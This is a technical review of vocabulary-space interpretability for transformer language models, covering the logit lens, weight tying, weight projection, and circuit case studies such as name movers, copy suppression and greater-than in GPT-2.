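Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, trained models with 29 million to 405 million parameters and compared each neuron's push on the logits with its effect on neurons in later layers. Most neurons in the 405-million-parameter models acted through later layers. The vocabulary projection described the few that affected the logits directly, most of them in the last layers. After training, 83% of neurons had a write vector pointing against the direction they respond to, up from half before training. Such a neuron partly cancels the signal that activated it, and a list of the tokens it promotes gives little indication of this.

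### One matrix or two

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector into logits, which is called weight tying. The residual stream therefore starts in output coordinates. But projecting a token's embedding mostly gives back that same token, and the model has to predict the next one.

Many models below a few billion parameters still tie their matrices, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, according to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026). Larger models such as DeepSeek-V3 usually have separate matrices. In the Qwen3 family, models with up to 4 billion parameters tie them, and those with 8 billion or more keep them separate.

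Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared the input and output matrices in an untied version of OLMo-1B. A token's input and output vectors had an average cosine of only 0.012. Even after they fitted the best linear map from one matrix to the other, the average was 0.574. The stream of an untied model therefore starts in coordinates almost unrelated to those of the output, and the layers have to convert it to the output's coordinates.

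Lopardo and colleagues also compared this model with a tied one. After fitting, the tied matrix had a cosine of 0.719 with the untied output matrix and 0.525 with the untied input matrix. They attribute this to the much larger gradients that the shared matrix receives from the output side early in training. The two models were trained on different versions of the same dataset, but tied and untied models from another pair of families showed the same pattern. A tied matrix is thus mainly an output matrix that also has to serve as input. This did not make early layers easier to read. Even with a fitted correction at each layer, predictions read from the tied model's input were 9.2 bits from its final output, compared with 7.0 bits for the untied model.

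Tying doesn't guarantee that the logit lens works either. In 2021 nostalgebraist extended the tests to models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including CTRL and GPT-Neo, an open replication of GPT-3. GPT-Neo is tied, like GPT-2, yet the lens produced very unlikely tokens at nearly every layer before the last. Running the vector through the model's last layer before projecting it greatly improved the results for some models, so the last layer seems to do much of the translating in those models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported the same failure in GPT-Neo and in BLOOM, another open model. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo have very similar architectures, so shared coordinates must depend on how a particular model was trained as well as on its residual connections.

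### Projecting all the weights

Earlier work had used shared coordinates to project what components write. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) went further and proposed projecting every weight in the model, including those that only read from the stream. They worked mainly with GPT-2 medium.

A neuron's key k doesn't add anything to the logits, so it isn't obvious what its top tokens would mean. Their argument uses a right-inverse of U, which is a matrix U′ with UU′ = I. Such a matrix exists because the vocabulary is larger than the dimension of the stream. Inserting it between the stream x and the key changes nothing:

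x·k = (xU)·(U′k)

The first factor is the stream's score for every token. If these scores are meaningful, U′k gives the neuron's weight on each one. The same step turns the matrix that computes a head's attention scores into a table with a row and a column for every token, showing which pairs attend to each other. The derivation leaves out biases and normalisation.

U has many right-inverses, and the standard choice is the pseudo-inverse, Uᵀ(UUᵀ)⁻¹. It is exact if one keeps all 50,257 entries, but people read only the highest ones. To measure how much that loses, Dar and colleagues drew 300 random vectors and recomputed their dot products from only the 1,000 highest entries of each projection. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the pseudo-inverse scored 0.10 and the transpose, Uᵀ, scored 0.83. The transpose isn't a right-inverse, though it would be one, up to scale, if the unembedding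 vectors were spread evenly in all directions. It also has a plain meaning in a tied model, where the entry it gives for token t is the key's dot product with that token's embedding. Dar and colleagues therefore used the transpose, which makes reading a key the same calculation as reading a write vector.

Their evidence varies in strength. Some attention heads had very clear tables. One head in layer 20 linked "on" to "behalf" and "within" to "bounds", and another in layer 19 linked the first letter of a word to its last fragment, as in "g" and "vernment". But they picked these heads by hand from 384 heads. For MLP neurons, they sampled examples at random from neurons whose key and write vectors shared at least 15% of their top 100 tokens. Only about 5% of neurons met this condition, although a neuron's key and write vector did overlap more than mismatched pairs. The shared topics in the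 examples included months and organs of the body.

A more systematic test used 60 film reviews. At each layer, it pooled the top 100 tokens of the most active neurons and parts of attention heads, then counted how many of the stream's top 100 tokens appeared in that pool. The pool covered more of these tokens than of the top 100 for a stream vector from a random place, so the weights' word lists bear some relation to what the model computes.

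Dar and colleagues also fine-tuned the last three layers of GPT-2 small to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then projected the changes in the weights. In the weights that read from the stream (the feed-forward keys and the attention heads' query, key and value matrices), many changes gave words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". The changes in the weights that write to the stream were not readable, which they call curious. This is probably because the fine-tuned model ended in a classifier with two outputs instead of U. Its last layers still had to read a stream written by the unchanged layers, but training no longer required them to write in the coordinates of the vocabulary. If so, the exception supports the idea that the output matrix keeps writes readable.

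Models trained from different random starting points have unrelated coordinates, so their weights can't be compared directly. Dar and colleagues projected the weights of two separately trained copies of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, into vocabulary space and correlated the results. Each layer of one copy matched best with the same layer of the other, whereas without the projection the matches looked random. The vocabulary provides common coordinates for the two models. However, BERT uses the same matrix for input and output embeddings, so this experiment can't separate input coordinates from output coordinates. A correlation over the whole vocabulary also doesn't show that the top few tokens describe what a weight does.

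The last experiment passed vectors from GPT-2 medium through the vocabulary into the fine-tuned layers of GPT-2 small, with no training to connect the two. If both models worked in one shared space, the combination should classify reviews well. It reached roughly 70% accuracy in 3 of 11 runs, and the other runs were not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Vocabulary coordinates evidently carry some usable information between models, but too unreliably to support the strong claim that the models share one space.

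### Directions that measure and directions that cause

Using the same projection for keys and write vectors hides a difference between them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes a direction that measures a concept from one that produces it in the model's output. Suppose the vocabulary has four words, each with a two-coordinate unembedding vector.

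| | king | queen | roi | reine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding vector | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Score for the vector (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Score for the vector (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Going from a male to a female word adds (1, 0) in both languages, and going from English to French adds (1, 1). The dot product of the stream with (1, 0) is the log odds of "queen" over "king", so (1, 0) measures gender. But adding (1, 0) to the stream also raises "roi" over "king", which makes the output more French. To change gender alone, one has to add (1, −1), which raises "queen" and "reine" and leaves "king" and "roi" unchanged.

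For a write vector, the ordinary projection gives the right answer. A neuron that writes (1, −1) has "queen" and "reine" at the top of its word list, and these are the words it promotes. A neuron whose key is (1, 0) detects only gender, because it responds when something pushes the stream towards female words but not to (0, 1), the push that changes only the language. Yet its word list puts "reine" first, with "queen" and "roi" tied for second, which makes it look like the neuron detects a mixture of gender and French.

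Park and colleagues show that multiplying a measuring direction by the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors converts it into a causing direction. In the example, this turns (1, 0) into (4, −4), which is the causing direction up to scale. Dar and colleagues' pseudo-inverse applies nearly the same correction to a key, because UUᵀ differs from the covariance matrix only by a constant factor and the treatment of the mean. So for keys, the projection that is better in theory is the one that lost most of its information when Dar and colleagues shortened it to a list.

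Park and colleagues tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words, such as "king" and "queen", lined up with a common direction much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. They then added the causing direction for the male-to-female concept to the final vector of contexts such as "Long live the". "Queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five, while the odds between "king" and "King" hardly changed.

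They also found that unrelated concepts were nearly at right angles when angles were measured with the inverse covariance matrix. This is weaker evidence, because a reply, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found the same orthogonality practically everywhere, including where the theory gives no reason for it. Unlike word lists, angles also depend on the choice of coordinates. If one stretches the space in which the model writes and shrinks U to compensate, the model's outputs stay the same but the angles between its write vectors change. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

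All of this concerns the final vector, which the output matrix U multiplies directly. Park and colleagues state that they don't address intermediate activations or weights. Applying the distinction to a key in layer 5 assumes that the key shares coordinates with the final vector, which is the point in question.

### What the output matrix adds to every list

Even for a vector in the right coordinates, the ranking depends partly on U. A token's score is the length of its unembedding vector times the component of the scored vector in that direction, so tokens with long unembedding vectors are more likely to rank near the top or bottom. Suppose we score a vector of random direction against 50,257 unembedding vectors of equal length. The top ten scores will be about 3.5 to 4.2 standard deviations above the average. If one token's unembedding vector is 20% longer than the others, that token will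 be in the top ten about eight times as often as any other token.

Which tokens benefit from having longer vectors depends on the model. In GPT-2, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) found that less probable tokens tend to have longer vectors. In OLMo-1B, Lopardo and colleagues found the longest vectors among fairly common tokens. McCormick (2025) compared GPT-2's neurons with its vocabulary, found that the closest tokens were often all very frequent or all very rare, and filtered out those results.

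U also amplifies some directions much more than others. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, split the output matrices of three open models into singular directions, each with a strength and a pattern of scores over the vocabulary. The strongest direction was 5.9 times as strong as the next in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 3.8 times in Gemma-2-2B and 1.9 times in GPT-OSS-120B. The top tokens for this direction were punctuation and words like "the" and "to" in GPT-OSS, and English words spelled with the long s, as in centuries-old books, in Gemma. A vector that points even slightly along such a direction can give these tokens high scores, whatever else it encodes. Miyashita didn't subtract the average unembedding vector first, so part of the strongest direction may be a shift common to all tokens' scores, which wouldn't affect their ranking.

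One remedy is to remove the strongest directions before projecting. Oh and colleagues compared the plain projection with versions that leave out the top one, four or eight. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a way to choose which directions to remove, by taking out one at a time and measuring how much the logits of frequent tokens change.

In models with LayerNorm, the bias b of the final normalisation is another reason the logit lens produces frequent words, because it adds a constant b·uₜ to the logit of each token t. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that in GPT-2 small this constant has a rank correlation of 0.78 with how often the word occurs in the training data. When they deleted the bias, the divergence between the model's average prediction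 and the word frequencies of the corpus rose from 0.14 to 0.83. In the largest GPT-2, it rose only from 0.14 to 0.17, so larger models must account for word frequency mostly in other ways.

The lens adds the same bias at every layer. If the stream at layer 3 has no clear content in output coordinates, the lens will still show common words, which can be mistaken for a "shallow guess" by the model. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* warns that common tokens can score well in tests of a lens whether or not the lens extracts anything real. To learn what the stream contains, a researcher can remove this effect by leaving out b·uₜ, but the result is then no longer the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. The lists for single components already exclude the bias. RMSNorm has no bias, so in most newer models any preference for common words has to come from the stream and U. A researcher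 can check for this preference by sorting the top tokens into frequency bands, as *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) does for each layer's top guess.

Near-duplicates make a list of top tokens look more consistent than it is. *Kronecker Embeddings* found that typographic variants of a word cluster together in both tied and untied models, so a vector that promotes "queen" almost inevitably promotes "Queen". After Park and colleagues' strongest intervention, the five most likely tokens were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women", which are only three distinct words. A top ten full of variants may result from a single coincidence, so anyone who counts it as ten pieces of evidence will be too confident.

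The length of the list is also arbitrary. Geva and colleagues showed their annotators 30 tokens, Oh and colleagues listed the 16 highest and 16 lowest, Miyashita used 20, and Dar and colleagues used 50 or 100. None of these cutoffs corresponds to anything in the model, which adds a score to every token. A list also omits the size of the scores. The same ten tokens could top the list for a neuron that adds 5 to their logits and for one that adds 0.01. They could also top the list for a neuron whose next 990 tokens score almost as high and have nothing to do with the first ten.

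## What has reading components this way revealed?

Despite these problems, vocabulary projections have helped researchers explain in detail how models carry out several tasks. The most convincing explanations also rest on interventions, in which researchers changed something inside the model to test what the projections suggested. Much of this work concerns GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Researchers number layers and heads from 0, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

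### Choosing between two names

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification, and Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced which attention heads perform it in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They generated sentences from 15 templates and 100 single-token first names, then measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. The difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time.

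To find the heads that act on the output, they developed path patching, a form of activation patching that limits a change to chosen routes through the model. They ran the model on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, took one head's output from that run, and inserted it into the run on the original sentence so that it could reach the logits directly or through MLP layers, but not through other heads. If the head normally helps the model choose "Mary", the logit difference should fall. It fell sharply when they replaced the output of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and rose sharply when they replaced that of heads 10.7 and 11.10, so the latter two normally work against the correct answer.

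Projection then showed what these heads write. The three helpful heads gave on average 59% of their attention to the correct name. The more they attended to either name, the more they wrote along that name's unembedding vector, with a correlation above 0.81. To test whether the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual vector at a name's position after the first MLP layer and multiplied it by the head's matrix W, which gives what the head would write if it attended only to that name. They then projected the result into vocabulary space. The name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of cases for each of the three heads, against less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues call them name mover heads. For the two opposing heads, they reversed the sign of the matrix, and the name was in the top five in 98% of cases, against 12% for an average head.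 These negative name movers lower the logit of whichever name they attend to.

This explains how the name gets to the output, but not how the model chooses it, since a head that copies any name could just as well copy "John". The choice depends on where the name movers attend, so Wang and colleagues used path patching again to find heads that affect the name movers' queries. They found four, in layers 7 and 8. These heads attend mostly to the second "John", and their output makes the name movers attend less to the first one. None of the four had a large direct effect on the logits, so a researcher who looked only at direct effects would have missed them.

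A word list would not have explained these four heads either, because most of their signal concerns position. Wang and colleagues copied the heads' outputs from altered sentences, in which the names or their positions differed, and found that the logit difference was roughly

2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 if the heads carry the original information about position and −1 if they carry the reverse. The value of t is 1 for the original repeated name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Reversing only the position made the model prefer "John", with a measured value of −0.99 where the formula gives −1.32. The vocabulary has no entry for a message like "ignore the name six tokens back".

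Wang and colleagues traced the signal further back to heads that detect the repetition. The circuit has 26 heads, including backup heads that take over when the name movers are missing. To test it, they replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences with unrelated names, and the logit difference kept 87% of its original value. However, they left the MLP layers in place and didn't explain what those layers contribute. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. For some sets, the two logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart, so the circuit is incomplete. These sets usually mixed heads with different roles, and Wang and colleagues left open what the circuit lacks.

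The explanation suggested a way to make the model fail. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, also repeating the correct name should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences like "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the correct one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about "John", the wrong name, did not increase the errors (0.4%). They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

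### Suppressing a copied word

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found an explanation for why it lowers the correct answer in the names task. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, earlier layers predict "love" again, and lowering its logit makes "war" more likely. In the names task, the name movers predict "Mary", which also appears earlier in the text, so the head lowers its logit even though "Mary" is correct.

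McDougall and colleagues supported this with two projections of the head's weights:

- **What the head writes.** For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated what the head would write if it attended to that token alone. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten that the head would suppress most. In real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.2% of the time.
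- **Where the head attends.** They used each token's unembedding vector as the head's query, as if the residual stream contained nothing but a prediction of that token, and compared it with the keys of all tokens. For 95.7% of tokens, the best match was the token's own key. GPT-2 uses one matrix for input and output, so the head might simply match similar vectors. But when McDougall and colleagues built the queries from input vectors as well, the match was much weaker.

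These projections describe an idealised head that sees one token at a time. To find out how much of the real head's behaviour the mechanism covers, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else the head does. At each position, they kept only what the head drew from the 5% of earlier tokens that the logit lens ranked as likeliest to come next. From each of those contributions, they kept only the part along that token's own unembedding vector, and only if it was negative. They replaced the rest with averages and compared the model's predictions with the original ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

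effect explained = 1 − D(mechanism only) / D(head's direct effect removed)

The result was 76.9%, rising to 88.1% in the 1% of cases where removing the head made the most difference. Restricting only which tokens the head could draw on preserved 95.2% of the effect, while restricting only what it could write preserved 81.1%. Most of the unexplained part therefore comes from treating each contribution as suppressing a single token, when the head also writes something else.

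The 76.9% is the best result of this kind for a head in ordinary text, but it depends on how much of the original head the test retains. The test keeps the head's actual attention weights on the selected tokens, so it doesn't explain how strongly the head attends to them. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict exactly when or how much the head will suppress. They recovered less of the effect when they instead reduced the head's queries to the unembedding vectors present in the stream, so something outside the vocabulary directions must also guide its attention.

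It is less clear why training produces such heads. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, so the head may moderate the model's confidence. It may also correct crude copying by earlier heads. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) supports this second idea with models of 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, which learned to copy the repeated name, the wrong answer in this case, before they developed heads that suppress it. But correction can't fully explain copy suppression, because *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found it in small models whose suppressing heads run in parallel with the copying heads and so can't respond to their output.

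### Predicting a later year

In both cases, the heads promote or suppress a word from the prompt. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studies a task whose answer isn't in the prompt. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. The total probability of later years minus that of all other two-digit years averaged 81.7% in GPT-2 small.

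They also used path patching, and took the replacement outputs from prompts with a start year ending in 01. A component that normally favours years after 1732 then favours years after 1701, so the model puts more probability on invalid years. The last four MLP layers and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects. Several other heads mattered because they pass the start year to the MLP layers.

Hanna and colleagues projected each component's output for every start year and arranged the scores in a grid, with start years down the side and possible end years across the top. For the MLPs in layers 9 and 10, the high scores filled the triangle where the end year is later than the start year. The table compares these patterns with how much the model's performance fell when the researchers patched a layer's direct path to the logits or its paths through later MLPs.

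| MLP layer | Pattern in the projection | Fall, direct path | Fall, through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Diagonal: the start year stands out | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | Triangle: all later years | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | Triangle: all later years | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | Roughly the next 50 years | not reported | none possible |

The pattern is most useful for layer 10, which acts mainly on the output. For the attention heads, the projection is just as clear but easy to misinterpret. In Hanna and colleagues' examples, the highest-scoring token in the whole vocabulary was the start year itself. Read literally, this means the head is promoting 32 as the answer, which is wrong. It makes more sense to read the projection as information for the MLP layers that happens to use the same direction as the output.

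No single neuron in layer 10 computes "greater than", and none could, because the cutoff has to move with the start year and a neuron's activation only scales its fixed scores. A sum of neurons can move the cutoff. Suppose there are only four years. Neuron 1 always has an activation of 1 and gives the years scores of −1, −3, −1 and 1. Neuron 2 gives them scores of 0, 1, 1 and 0, and its activation falls as the start year rises.

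| Start year | Activation of neuron 2 | Total for 01 | Total for 02 | Total for 03 | Total for 04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 02 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 03 | 0 | −1 | −3 | −1 | 1 |

The totals are positive for exactly the years after the start year, but neuron 2's top tokens ("02", "03") don't show this. Hanna and colleagues found that most of the layer's 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 hardly mattered for the task. The ten most important together produced a rough version of the triangle, and adding more made it sharper.

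To test the whole circuit, the researchers fed the correct start year only to the circuit's connections and "01" to everything else. The model kept 89.5% of its performance. When they swapped the inputs, the probability difference fell to −36.6%, meaning the model favoured invalid years. The circuit also accounts for a mistake the model makes when the prompt gives the end of a war and asks for its start. The model should predict an earlier year, but it uses the same circuit and predicts a later one.

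*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) found the same components with a different method. A transcoder is a second model that imitates an MLP layer using a small number of active features at a time. For a prompt of this kind, the most relevant features were in layer 10 and received their input through head 9.1. However, the result doesn't necessarily hold for other models, even closely related ones. According to *What Survives Distillation?* (2026), DistilGPT-2, a shallower model trained to imitate GPT-2, has no counterpart to the heads in layers 9 to 11. It kept 87.7% of the performance on the years task but lost the circuit for the names task entirely.

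### Choosing a letter in a multiple-choice test

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) applies projection and patching to larger models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In its simplest task, the prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is and offers four colours labelled A to D. It also uses two standard benchmarks. The main results are for Olmo 7B, which has 32 layers.

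In the projections, the MLP layers raised the logits of all four letters by similar amounts. Attention in layers 26, 27 and 29 raised the correct letter's logit above the others. Only one to four of the 32 heads in a layer had a noticeable effect on any of the letters.

Patching showed that the model's answer is determined before it appears in the projection. Wiegreffe and colleagues ran the same question with the correct option moved, which changed the answer from A to B, for example. They then copied the residual vector at the last position from this run into the original run, one layer at a time. Copying it at layer 24 or later switched the model's answer, and a single head in layer 24 was responsible, but the projection at that layer didn't yet show the answer. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the correct option, and that layer 29 supplies the letter found there.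 If so, the head resembles the four heads that steer attention in the names task, which also carry a position that later components turn into a token.

One variant of the task labelled the options Q, Z, R and X. Projection showed that the middle layers of Olmo and the smaller Qwen model favoured the letters A, B, C and D instead, which accuracy alone would not have revealed. Olmo switched to the right labels only at layer 29. In patching, too, copied vectors brought in the new labels only from that layer on. This late switch may be one reason why some models do badly with unusual labels.

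### Losing the right count

These studies explain how models reach correct answers. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) used the same tools to explain a failure. They gave models with 2 to 9 billion parameters prompts like "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with correct answers spread evenly over 1, 2 and 3. Most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Yet in most layers, a linear probe could recover the count from the vector at the end of the word with more than 80% accuracy.

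Datta and colleagues used the logit lens on prompts that the model got wrong, tracking the probability of the wrong answer minus that of the correct count. This difference grew in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention heads added about 9 percentage points to it and the last MLP added about 8. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the last MLP caused almost all the growth, adding about 7.5 points. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models compute the right answer and a few late components then suppress it.

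This conclusion is less secure than the ones about GPT-2. Because Datta and colleagues selected wrong answers, the gap has to be positive at the end, and some layer has to have widened it. The gap can also widen without anything pushing the correct count down. If the probability of "1" rises from 5% to 40% while that of the correct count, "2", rises from 5% to 30%, the gap grows by 10 points even though "2" has gained 25. Patching gave only limited support. One head in Qwen's last layer reduced the recovery of the correct answer by 10–15%, and they describe patching as less precise than the lens for this purpose.

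It is also possible that the correct count never reaches the output's coordinates in a usable form, as *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* found in other counting tasks. The last layers might then default to a common answer, which would fit the fact that Qwen outputs "1" almost regardless of the word.

### Reading what is in an image

Vision-language models convert an image into a sequence of vectors and process them alongside the text. The logit lens gives mostly noise for image vectors in early layers. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (Feucht, Krojer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate these vectors into readable words using some of the model's own attention heads.

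They started with a narrow task, transcribing a random English word they had placed on a photograph. For every head, they projected its output just before the model wrote the word and recorded the probability of the correct word. Unlike direct logit attribution, this score normalises each head's output separately, so a head that writes a tiny vector in the right direction can score as high as one that writes a large vector. The top-ranked heads still mattered. In four models with 2 to 34 billion parameters, replacing the outputs of the top 10% of heads with averages destroyed the ability to transcribe, while replacing those of the same number of random heads from late layers did less damage.

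The heads do more than transcribe text. When the researchers forced them to attend to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B produced "feathers". The researchers therefore built a new lens by adding the selected heads' matrices W into a single matrix L. They multiplied an image vector by L and projected the result into vocabulary space. The output approximates what these heads would write if they all attended to that part of the image. Unlike a fitted lens, L comes from the model's own weights, although the transcription task determines which heads to include.

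With this lens, words like "cloud" appeared for the matching parts of an image starting at layer 0, the input to the language model. The lens also distinguished almost perfectly, at every layer, whether an image contained a given object. It was much worse at locating the object. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the overlap between the predicted and true regions was 0.190 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.161 for the plain logit lens and 0.167 for a lens built from random heads. Feucht and colleagues think this may be partly because these models store information about the whole image in arbitrary places.

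They tested whether the model uses these directions by running the lens backwards. For a word with unembedding vector u, they calculated the vector that L would turn into u, using only L's strongest directions because a full inverse had no effect. They then edited the image vectors by subtracting the vector for the object in the picture and adding the vector for another object. After they replaced "ant" with "iPod", Qwen3-VL-2B described an iPod with a glossy, reddish-brown finish on a plant stem. Across 256 images, a language model judging the captions rated these edits more effective than edits made with the unembedding vectors themselves.

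The edits show that the model uses these directions to name what is in an image. They are weaker evidence about whether it uses them for anything else, because the captions probably depend on the same heads. In Qwen3-VL-2B, removing the heads didn't affect answers to yes-or-no questions or questions about numbers, and it affected answers to other questions only slightly more than removing random heads did.

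### What the successes have in common

Most of the components that researchers have explained through projection are in late layers, as one would expect if vectors written near the end persist to the output and share its coordinates. In some models, earlier components can be just as readable. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studied a transformer that fills in number grids. Projections showed that heads in layers 4 and 5 lower the scores of digits already present in particular rows or columns. Replacing one such head's output with its average raised the logits it should suppress by 1.43 and lowered those in a control group by 0.17. But each token in this model stands for placing a digit in a cell, so the vocabulary is an unusually close match for the concepts the heads deal with.

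In the other cases, the researchers got a similar match by choosing suitable tasks. Wang and colleagues used only names that are single tokens. Hanna and colleagues left out years that GPT-2 stores as one token, so that the last two digits would always be their own token. Feucht and colleagues left out words that the models split into pieces. The researchers also knew beforehand which tokens to look at, so they could check whether a component raised "Mary" over "John" or gave later years higher scores. They rarely had to guess its role from a list of unfamiliar words. The successes are therefore better evidence for splitting a known logit difference among components than for reading top-token lists without a hypothesis. The biggest exception is copy suppression, which McDougall and colleagues tested on ordinary text and for almost any token.

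The choice of inputs also matters, because many heads do their characteristic work only on some inputs and are otherwise inactive. The viewer described in *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) therefore first selects the components that matter for a given prediction, then lists the tokens they promote and suppress.

Researchers also used projection and intervention in different orders. For the names and the years, they found the components with path patching and then described them with projection. Feucht and colleagues used projection to find the heads and ablation to confirm them. One could object that this second test is circular, because removing heads that were picked for adding to the answer's logit will lower that logit whatever else they do.

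*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) answers this objection with a control. The model answered questions about a fact hidden in a long text, and the method ranked heads by how much they added to the answer's logit by drawing on the place where the fact was stated. Removing the top heads sharply reduced the quality of the answers. Other heads added just as much to the answer's logit but drew on other parts of the text, and removing them did no more harm than removing random heads. Adding to the answer's logit was therefore not enough to make a head important for the task.

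Interventions can also reveal components that projection misses. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined cases where models write the wrong sign in a mathematical answer. In Gemma, the late heads had no direct effect on the choice of sign, but removing them changed it in one type of problem because they act through later MLP layers. The experimenters therefore removed every head in turn rather than rely on direct contributions. In Qwen, removing any single head changed the wrong sign's lead by at most 0.17 logits, while removing MLP layers together lowered it by 2.52.

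## How many components can be read, and do the readings predict behaviour?

The components in the previous section were special cases that researchers looked for because they mattered for a task. Learning how often vocabulary projection works requires sampling components at random and deciding what counts as success. A word list is coherent if its words share a theme. It is predictive if amplifying the component makes the listed words more likely and removing it makes them less likely. Coherence is easier to measure, and the early surveys measured little else.

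### Counting coherent lists

Geva and colleagues' annotation study used ten random write vectors from each layer, for a total of 120 in GPT-2 and 160 in the Wikipedia model. Annotators described every pattern that covered at least four of a vector's top 30 tokens and classified each pattern as semantic (such as mammals), syntactic (such as past-tense verbs) or, in the Wikipedia model only, names. Each vector took 8.5 minutes on average.

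The study's 36.7% for GPT-2 is a share of top tokens, not of readable vectors. The figure would be much the same if a third of the vectors had perfect lists and the rest had nothing, or if every vector had a theme covering a third of its list. The average number of patterns per vector is more informative. It was 1.1 in GPT-2 and 1.5 in the Wikipedia model, against about 0.5 for random vectors. Patterns appeared in every layer, and in GPT-2 they covered between 20% and 65% of a layer's top tokens.

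Real write vectors stand out more clearly from random ones if one ignores categories, such as names, that make up a large part of the vocabulary. In the Wikipedia model's random vectors, the annotators found names, which are common in that model's vocabulary, but no semantic or syntactic patterns. In GPT-2, semantic patterns covered 24.9% of the real vectors' top tokens and 4% of the random vectors' top tokens.

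Also in 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black extended this kind of reading from neurons to whole weight matrices. They used the singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as

W = Σ σᵢ aᵢbᵢᵀ

so that an input along direction aᵢ produces an output along bᵢ with strength σᵢ. This gives attention heads something like a neuron's key and write vector. Many of the strongest directions in GPT-2 had coherent word lists. But the decomposition forces the directions to be at right angles to each other, and there is no reason why the concepts a head uses should be.

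In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues sorted GPT-2's neurons by the distribution of each neuron's scores over the whole vocabulary, which didn't require judging any themes. They called a neuron a prediction neuron if most of its scores were near zero and a few were very high, and a suppression neuron if most were near zero and a few were very low. Prediction neurons became common in the second half of the model, and suppression neurons in the last layers. The shape of the distribution shows whether a neuron singles out a small set of tokens, which a top-ten list can't show.

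Researchers have also counted how many neurons can be read from the texts that activate them. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, one annotator looked at the ten texts that most activated each of 50 neurons from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, and found a clear pattern for 14 neurons. The annotator found one for 15 out of 50 sparse autoencoder features and 27 out of 50 transcoder features, although 16 of those 27 responded only to surface patterns such as a particular word. The samples are small and there was only one annotator, but the results suggest that most neurons in a middle layer can't be read from their activating texts either.

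### Finding a theme in a weak list

Projecting any vector onto the vocabulary gives 30 top-scoring tokens, even if the vector lies mostly in directions that barely affect the logits. Geva and colleagues required only four of the 30 tokens to match for a pattern to count, and their annotators found one pattern for every two random vectors. The random vectors were needed to tell how many of the patterns in the model's own vectors were accidental.

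Language models that write descriptions have the same weakness. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* uses an automatic test in which a language model summarises what activates a neuron, then uses its summary to predict where the neuron will be active in new text. Gemma-2-2B's neurons scored 0.710 and sparse autoencoder features scored 0.782, but neurons in an untrained copy of the model with random weights still scored 0.679. The summaries for the untrained model may well be correct, because an untrained neuron can still respond to particular tokens. If so, a good score isn't evidence that the description has captured something the model learned.

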